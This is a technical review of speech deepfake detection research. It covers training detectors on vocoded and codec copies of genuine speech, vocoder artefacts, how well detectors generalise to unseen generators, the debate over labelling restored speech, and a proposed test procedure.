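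Wang and Yamagishi used the new data in two ways. First, they continued pre-training the front end, a wav2vec 2.0 model that had learned from human speech in many languages. They repeated its masking task on the vocoded speech, which took six days on four Nvidia A100 cards, and then trained the detector on the original ten-hour set. Second, they trained the whole detector on the large set, with labels.

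| Front end | Pooled EER, detector trained on the ten-hour set | Pooled EER, detector trained on the large set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.13% | 10.92% |
| After continued pre-training | 10.54% | not tested |
| Difference between the two | 9.07% | not tested |
| Distilled difference | 9.98% | 12.26% |

Continued pre-training of the front end helped a little, and taking the difference between the outputs of the original and retrained front ends helped more. The two produce nearly the same features most of the time, but in one example the retrained front end produced a spike at a consonant in a vocoded utterance. The same subtraction with two front ends trained only on human speech had made the pooled EER worse, so having two models doesn't by itself explain the gain.

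Using two front ends doubles the size of the detector, so Wang and Yamagishi used distillation to train a single "student" model to output the absolute difference between their outputs. This kept about half of the improvement, but giving the distillation term ten times as much weight raised the pooled EER from 9.98% to 20.09%.

Training the distilled detector on the large set raised its overall EER to 12.26%, mostly because of WaveFake, where its EER rose from 1.30% to 24.17%. On the trimmed ASVspoof 2021 LA set, its EER fell from 14.97% to 9.53%. The improvement was on telephone audio, perhaps because VoxCeleb2 contains similar compression. Combining the small and large sets raised the detector's pooled EER to 20.90%, and the researchers don't know why. They also couldn't test the full effect of the 9,440 hours, since their computers could handle only a random sample in each pass, with as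 many mini-batches as the standard ASVspoof set provides.

The 2023 paper's baseline repeats the best 2022 configuration, so it also serves as an unplanned check on the earlier results. The pooled EER was almost the same, at 11.13% against 11.27%. On WaveFake, though, the repeat scored 7.33%, compared with 2.50% the first time, even though both figures are averages over three runs. A gap of a few points between two detectors on a single test set may therefore not reflect a real difference, while the pooled figures look more stable.

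### AntiDeepfake

By 2025, vocoded data was one of several kinds of training data. The detector in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), for example, was trained partly on "pseudo-spoof" recordings, which are human speech passed through neural vocoders and codecs. Yamagishi's group did something similar on a much larger scale in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced AntiDeepfake, a family of speech models that anyone can download and use as detectors or front ends.

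Post-training is an extra stage between self-supervised pre-training and fine-tuning for a particular task. Unlike the continued pre-training of 2023, it uses labels. Ge and colleagues took existing wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, added an averaging step and a single output layer, and trained each one to separate genuine speech from speech with artefacts. The training data included 56,370 hours of genuine speech, about 90% of it from one collection in eight languages, and 18,280 hours of the other kind:

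| Type of artefact | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vocoded speech | 8,826 | 48% |
| Text-to-speech and voice conversion | 6,164 | 34% |
| Restored speech (old recordings with the quality improved) | 1,822 | 10% |
| Speech rebuilt by neural codecs | 1,469 | 8% |

The group itself made about 7,070 hours of the vocoded speech from VoxCeleb2 and LibriTTS. The restored speech had also been through a vocoder, so more than half of the total was copy-synthesis in a broad sense.

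The largest model, with 2.2 billion parameters, reached an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild without training on that collection. The distilled detector of 2023 had scored 6.10%. Size explains at most part of the improvement, because an AntiDeepfake model with 317 million parameters, the same number as the distilled detector, scored 1.91%. Other researchers have begun to build on these models, and the detector in *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses one as its front end.

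*DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit of 61 detectors, presents AntiDeepfake's low error rates on ASVspoof 2019 as evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar data, but Ge and colleagues list ASVspoof 2019 among their training sources. They did not train on In-the-Wild, but that test set may now be too easy. For *ML-ITW* (2026), Li, Xue and colleagues collected speech in 14 languages from seven social media platforms. Two detectors with EERs of 5.06% and 7.25% on In-the-Wild scored 40.49% and 49.40% on the new collection. The study did not test AntiDeepfake.

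AntiDeepfake also performed poorly on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of recordings that circulated on social media in 2024. Without fine-tuning, the best model's EER was 25.78%. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's training portion, a model with 965 million parameters reached 11.85% on four-second segments and 8.29% on fifty-second ones. Without post-training, the same model reached 19.95% and 11.21%, so post-training helped more on the shorter segments.

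Ge and colleagues did not train a model on each type of data separately, so it is unclear how much the vocoded half contributed. They suggest that vocoded, restored and codec speech might be enough without any text-to-speech or voice conversion. One comparison weakly supports this. The distilled detector of 2023, whose fake training data was all vocoded, scored 15.38% on the four-second segments after fine-tuning on the benchmark, better than the 17.15% of an AntiDeepfake model of the same size. Before fine-tuning, it was much worse, at 43.00% against 32.80%. The two models also differ in their front ends and training losses.

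It is also unclear whether so many hours were necessary. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, criticise AntiDeepfake for "naive data aggregation". They trained a detector on all 6,400 hours of 12 pooled datasets, and its EER averaged 3.29% over ten test sets. They then kept at most 500 fakes from each combination of speech source and generator, with genuine speech in proportion. Training on the remaining 200 or so hours lowered the average EER to 2.77%.

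## How to test a detector on unseen vocoders and processed genuine speech

An error rate measures how often a detector is wrong, not which cues it uses. The cues matter when the audio changes, because a detector that relies on one vocoder's artefacts may miss fakes from another and may flag genuine speech that has passed through similar software. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), both problems are fundamental: detectors have to handle fakes from unseen generators, and every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

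### What a detector may have learned

Many neural vocoders receive acoustic features at a low rate and upsample them in several steps to the rate of the finished audio. In *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, Liu and Liu (2026) explain how this can add an artefact, a faint, constant tone. A common type of upsampling layer inserts zeros between the incoming values and combines neighbouring values using learned weights. If the layer doubles the rate, odd and even output samples use different weights. Suppose one set of weights adds up to 0.9 and the other to 1.1. A constant input of 1 then comes out as 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, and this alternation is a tone whose frequency equals the layer's input rate.

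The frequencies of such tones are predictable. The voice-cloning system OpenVoice produces audio at 22,050 Hz, and its last two layers each double the sampling rate. The input to the first of those layers therefore has a rate of 5,512.5 Hz, and a tone can appear at that frequency. A related calculation for another system, CosyVoice2, predicts tones at 6,000 and 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near both frequencies in the average spectrum of 200 recordings.

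NSF vocoders are likely to produce phase errors, another kind of artefact, because their training loss does not account for phase. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Yamagishi, built five small detectors, each for one kind of artefact. They trained these "experts" on genuine speech that they had deliberately altered, for example by discarding the phase and rebuilding it with a simple rule. Each expert outputs a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours a fake.

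The phase expert's average score was 0.61 on the NSF attack in ASVspoof 2019 and −0.39 on genuine speech. In a newer dataset, the tone expert averaged about 3.0 on two systems that use the WaveGlow vocoder, or odds of roughly 20 to 1 that the speech is fake. It stayed below 0.2 on all the other systems.

However, the traces evidently depend on the features a vocoder receives as well as on the vocoder itself. Three text-to-speech systems in the newer dataset use the same combination of NSF and HiFi-GAN, but the phase expert's average scores on them were 0.44, −0.06 and −0.20. This dependence is a problem for copy-synthesis, which gives the vocoder only features from real speech.

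Detectors can also rely on silence, which has nothing to do with vocoders. Trimming it raised one detector's EER from 2.98% to 15.56%. When Negroni and colleagues added a sixth expert that used only the lengths of silences, the combined system's EER on ASVspoof 2019 fell from 19.76% to about 12%. The new expert responded most strongly to the attack that pairs Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN, to which the other five had responded only weakly.

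Training on vocoded data makes a detector less dependent on silence. Wang and Yamagishi's detector trained on the standard ASVspoof 2019 set with RawBoost augmentation had a lower EER on the untrimmed test recordings than their best detector trained on vocoded data (0.22% against 2.21%), but a higher one after they trimmed the silence (9.16% against 3.79%).

### Where training on vocoded data failed

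Even without the silence cue, a detector can fit its training data and still fail on other speech. Wang and Yamagishi also used the vocoded data to train their two detectors that had no self-supervised front end, one with hand-crafted features and the other AASIST. The training loss of both fell to zero, but even with the best vocoded training set, their pooled EERs were 51.35% and 48.41%, about the same as guessing. Training on the standard set had given 37.68% and 25.10%.

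Another test used the standard ASVspoof 2019 training set as test data. It contains the same genuine utterances as the vocoded set, plus fakes from complete synthesis systems. The EER was 28.08% for the detector with hand-made features, 42.46% for AASIST and 1.47% for the detector with the self-supervised front end. All three had trained on these genuine utterances, so the two weaker detectors had presumably learned traces left by the four training vocoders but not by the complete systems.

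Wang and Yamagishi offer a tentative explanation. Their earlier work had found that conventional detectors pick up high-frequency details of the ASVspoof 2019 recordings that don't carry over to other data, while a self-supervised model relies mainly on the lower half of the frequency range. The vocoded sets come from the same recordings and may contain similar misleading details. They did not test this explanation, and it does not easily account for the result on In-the-Wild, where vocoded data lowered the EER of the detector with hand-made features from 72.19% to 28.60%.

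Wang and Yamagishi grouped the fakes in the trimmed ASVspoof 2021 DF set by type of vocoder. The self-supervised detector did worse on fakes from autoregressive vocoders but did well on those from conventional signal-processing vocoders, although the training data included neither type. A vocoder's absence from the training data is therefore a poor guide to how hard its fakes will be to detect.

These vocoders were also only partly unseen, because the development set contains speech from both WaveNet and WORLD. The researchers didn't train the detector on that speech, but they kept the version that performed best on it.

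### One good vocoder or many?

In *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared vocoders one at a time as sources of training data. They trained seven detectors, each on a single speaker's recordings and copies of them made with one vocoder. They then tested every detector on ShiftySpeech, a collection of more than 3,000 hours, with speech from 12 vocoders applied to six kinds of recording.

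| Training vocoder | Japanese speech | YouTube | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 1.22% | 17.17% | 9.14% |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 3.35% | 22.46% | 14.60% |
| Full-band MelGAN | 4.89% | 27.14% | 16.27% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.19% | 26.55% | 17.63% |
| MelGAN | 11.16% | 26.09% | 17.99% |
| MelGAN (large) | 6.97% | 30.26% | 18.94% |
| WaveGlow | 15.98% | 42.23% | 32.37% |

Training on HiFi-GAN output gave the best results on all six kinds of recording, and training on WaveGlow output gave the worst. The tones that Negroni and colleagues found may explain WaveGlow's result. If a vocoder leaves a loud and unusual trace, a detector can separate the training data by that trace alone and learn nothing about quieter ones.

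Training on more vocoders did not guarantee better detection. When Garg and colleagues trained detectors on six of the seven vocoders at a time, the average EERs were around 14% to 15%, worse than with HiFi-GAN alone. An ensemble of five detectors trained only on HiFi-GAN copies reached 5.70% on In-the-Wild, slightly better than the 6.10% Wang and Yamagishi achieved with thousands of hours of vocoded speech.

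The same results also support using several vocoders together. The six vocoders other than HiFi-GAN gave an average EER of 14.79% when combined. Separately, they ranged from 14.60% to 32.37%, with a mean of 19.6%, so the mixture was almost as good as the best of them and far better than a typical one. This makes a mixture useful when the best vocoder isn't known in advance, and Garg and colleagues learned that HiFi-GAN was the best only from the test results.

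The choice of test vocoders also favoured HiFi-GAN. Eleven of the 12, including HiFi-GAN itself, were generative adversarial networks (GANs). The other, WaveGrad, is a diffusion model, which turns noise into speech in gradual steps. The collection had no autoregressive, signal-processing or NSF vocoders, so it cannot show whether HiFi-GAN alone would prepare a detector for those.

*Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026) concludes that the number of generation methods in the training data matters more than the number of hours. It reports that training on SpeechFake led to better results on unfamiliar data than training on SpoofCeleb, even though SpeechFake had less than half as much training audio. This comparison is weak by itself because the two datasets differ in many other ways, but Huang and colleagues' pruning experiment, which kept every generator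 but fewer fakes from each, is consistent with the conclusion.

Some developers use as many vocoders as they can find. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes fake training data made with 28 public vocoders, including an NSF model, on the assumption that a vocoder is equivalent to "an ideal text-to-speech engine or voice converter".

The two sets of findings are compatible. Using six similar vocoders may be little better than using one good one, but a vocoder that works on a different principle can add a trace that the others don't leave. A few good vocoders from each family are therefore the safer choice for a system that has to detect many kinds of attack.

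### Newer vocoders and neural codecs

Older training data prepares detectors badly for newer vocoders. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) took eight detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them separately on 17 generators. For the vocoders, they used copy-synthesis on audiobook recordings. The best detector had an EER as low as 0.57% on early GAN vocoders and 1.00% on DiffWave, an early diffusion vocoder. On newer models, the lowest EER from any detector was 14.37% for SiFi-GAN, 17.49% for Vocos, 23.58% for RFWave and 25.92% for BigVGAN. Of these newer models, SiFi-GAN is the most similar to the NSF model, since it also builds speech from a source signal at the speaker's pitch.

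Those figures are optimistic because the best detector for each vocoder was chosen after testing. But none of the eight detectors had trained on vocoded data. Such training may narrow the gap, since training on HiFi-GAN copies gave an average EER of 9.14% on the ShiftySpeech test vocoders, which include BigVGAN and Vocos.

Four of the text-to-speech systems in the benchmark end with HiFi-GAN, which makes it possible to see how much the earlier stages matter. Here are the EERs of two of the detectors, both with self-supervised front ends:

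| System, with HiFi-GAN as vocoder | XLSR-SLS | XLSR-Conformer |
|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 2.58% | 26.72% |
| YourTTS | 5.46% | 15.49% |
| Grad-TTS | 44.34% | 2.31% |
| Matcha-TTS | 48.36% | 49.85% |

The figures within each column differ, so the vocoder alone does not determine the result. The systems may use different copies of HiFi-GAN and different voices, which could account for part of the variation. Even so, a good result on one system is weak evidence that the detector will do well on another system with the same vocoder.

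Neural codecs, which compress speech into discrete tokens and decode them back into sound, are a bigger change. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, retrained four existing detectors on fakes from vocoders and six codecs, then tested them on a seventh codec. The detectors' equal error rates on it were between 15.7% and 28.2%. With a threshold fixed on development data, the detectors missed 70% to 79% of the seventh codec's fakes.

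Xu, Li and Zhang's own detector also uses what is left of a recording after music-separation software removes the voice. It cut the equal error rate (EER) on the seventh codec to 6.1%, but it still missed 28% of the fakes when the threshold was fixed in advance.

Copy-synthesis also works with codecs, and it shows the same gap between re-synthesised speech and actual deepfakes. In *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on genuine recordings passed through codecs, then tested the detectors on speech from complete codec-based generators, collected mostly from the developers' demonstration pages.

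| Training | ASVspoof 2019 | 17 generators | 40 newer generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.12% | 18.92% | 32.06% |
| Codec copies of genuine speech | 1.51% | 11.91% | 27.07% |
| AntiDeepfake, no further training | 0.11% | 3.95% | 22.19% |
| AntiDeepfake, then codec copies | 0.07% | 3.56% | 22.19% |

Codec copies clearly helped the ordinary detector but did not help AntiDeepfake on the newer generators, even though its EER there was still 22.19%. Chen and colleagues give three reasons why copies differ from real fakes: unseen generators leave new artefacts, the pauses at the ends of recordings differ, and so do the words and speakers. They also suspect that the longer recordings in the newer set made that set harder.

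### Is re-vocoded genuine speech fake?

So far, a vocoded copy of a genuine recording has counted as a fake. Some researchers reject that label because the person did say those words in that voice. Noise suppression and speech restoration often rebuild the waveform with similar neural networks, so the label affects ordinary users as well as test scores.

Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) present *AUDDT*, a toolkit that runs a detector on 31 datasets and labels vocoded genuine speech as real. Under this labelling, the detector they tested classified only 2% of WaveFake correctly. It also flagged as fake 82% of genuine recordings processed with speech enhancement. They conclude that detectors probably use vocoder and codec traces as a "shortcut", and they warn that training on vocoded speech will make false alarms more common.

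The 82% figure comes from one detector, which combines a wav2vec 2.0 front end with AASIST and was trained only on ASVspoof 2019 data. It was not trained on vocoded copies, so the figure does not measure Wang and Yamagishi's method. Enhancement may not be the only cause. The same detector was close to chance on SpoofCeleb, a collection of speech recorded outside studios, and it correctly classified only 8.7% of genuine speech that had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Comparing the detector's results on each enhanced recording and its original would separate the effect of enhancement from other causes.

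Still, the warning is reasonable. Wang and Yamagishi label re-synthesised genuine speech as spoofed, and restored speech is in the same class as deepfakes in AntiDeepfake's training data. If AntiDeepfake flags a restored interview, it is classifying the recording as it was trained to.

*LJ-Spoof* (Subramani, Ali and Malik, 2026) presents a training set that labels vocoded genuine speech as bona fide. The dataset covers one speaker, 30 families of text-to-speech systems and about 500 variants. Subramani and colleagues pass both genuine and synthetic speech through the same five vocoders and codecs without changing the labels, so the vocoder's trace no longer separates the classes. They argue that a detector should look for manipulated content, emotion or voice, none of which re-synthesis changes. They did not train a detector on the data, so it is not yet known how well this works.

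Labelling copies as spoofed is useful because it teaches the detector to recognise traces that real attacks share. Training on vocoded data more than halved the EER on In-the-Wild in Wang and Yamagishi's experiments, and training on codec copies cut the EER on 17 generators from 18.92% to 11.91% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A detector trained to ignore those traces has to rely on mistakes in the words, rhythm or intonation, which become rarer as synthesis improves. CodecFake-Omni, another dataset, labels codec copies of genuine speech as spoofed for this reason.

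The dispute is partly about what the detector is for. A journalist with an old recording needs to know whether the person said the words, and restoration doesn't change the answer. A bank may be willing to send any re-synthesised call to a human agent, as long as its customers' phones don't use neural noise suppression.

A detector could also report both facts. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Real?*, trained one to sort speech into four classes, according to whether the source was human or synthetic and whether someone had processed it. The processing was voice quality conversion, which makes a voice breathy or creaky, for example. They tested the detector on 2,000 recordings of each kind from ASVspoof 5:

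| Recording | Judged human | Judged synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,894 | 106 |
| Genuine, processed | 1,317 | 683 |
| Synthetic | 38 | 1,962 |
| Synthetic, processed | 229 | 1,771 |

The detector was evidently much better at recognising that a recording had been processed than at telling whether the original was genuine. It made only two mistakes in 8,000 when recognising processing, but it classified 34% of the processed genuine recordings as synthetic, compared with 5% of the unprocessed ones.

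Training can teach a detector to accept genuine speech after a particular kind of processing. An ordinary two-class detector trained on voice quality conversion accepted only 12% of genuine recordings after a restoration program called Sidon had processed them. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues added Sidon's output to the training data, with human speech still labelled as genuine, the detector accepted 88%, and its EER between restored human and restored synthetic speech was 2.27%. This supports the labels in LJ-Spoof, at least when the detector has trained on the restoration program's output. Training on voice quality conversion alone did not work for Sidon, so each new program may need its own training examples.

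False alarms can also be deliberate. *Proteus* (2026) describes an automated search through 17,405 combinations of audio effects for ones that mislead a commercial detector from Resemble AI. It was far easier to push genuine speech towards a "fake" score than to push fake speech towards a "genuine" one. The search used only four genuine and four fake recordings, but it suggests that someone could discredit an authentic recording with modest editing.

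### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to know how a detector will behave outside its training data.

1. Give each test recording two labels, one for its source (human or synthetic) and one for any processing. The results are then usable whichever side of the labelling dispute the operator takes.
2. List every vocoder and codec in the training data, the front end's training data and the development set. Then test on at least one family that appears in none of them. Another GAN vocoder is not enough if the detector has already trained on several.
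3. For each unseen vocoder, test copies of genuine recordings and also the output of at least two complete text-to-speech systems. If the detector catches the copies and misses the complete systems, copy-synthesis is a poor substitute for real attacks in that case.
4. Trim the silences, then run a detector that measures only silence on the same files. If it still beats chance, the test set is giving away answers.
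5. Pass genuine recordings through the noise suppression, restoration and compression that real users are likely to have, and compare the false alarm rate before and after on the same recordings.
6. Fix the threshold on the development data. Report missed fakes for each generator and false alarms for each kind of processing, including the worst of each, since an average can hide a generator that gets through almost every time.
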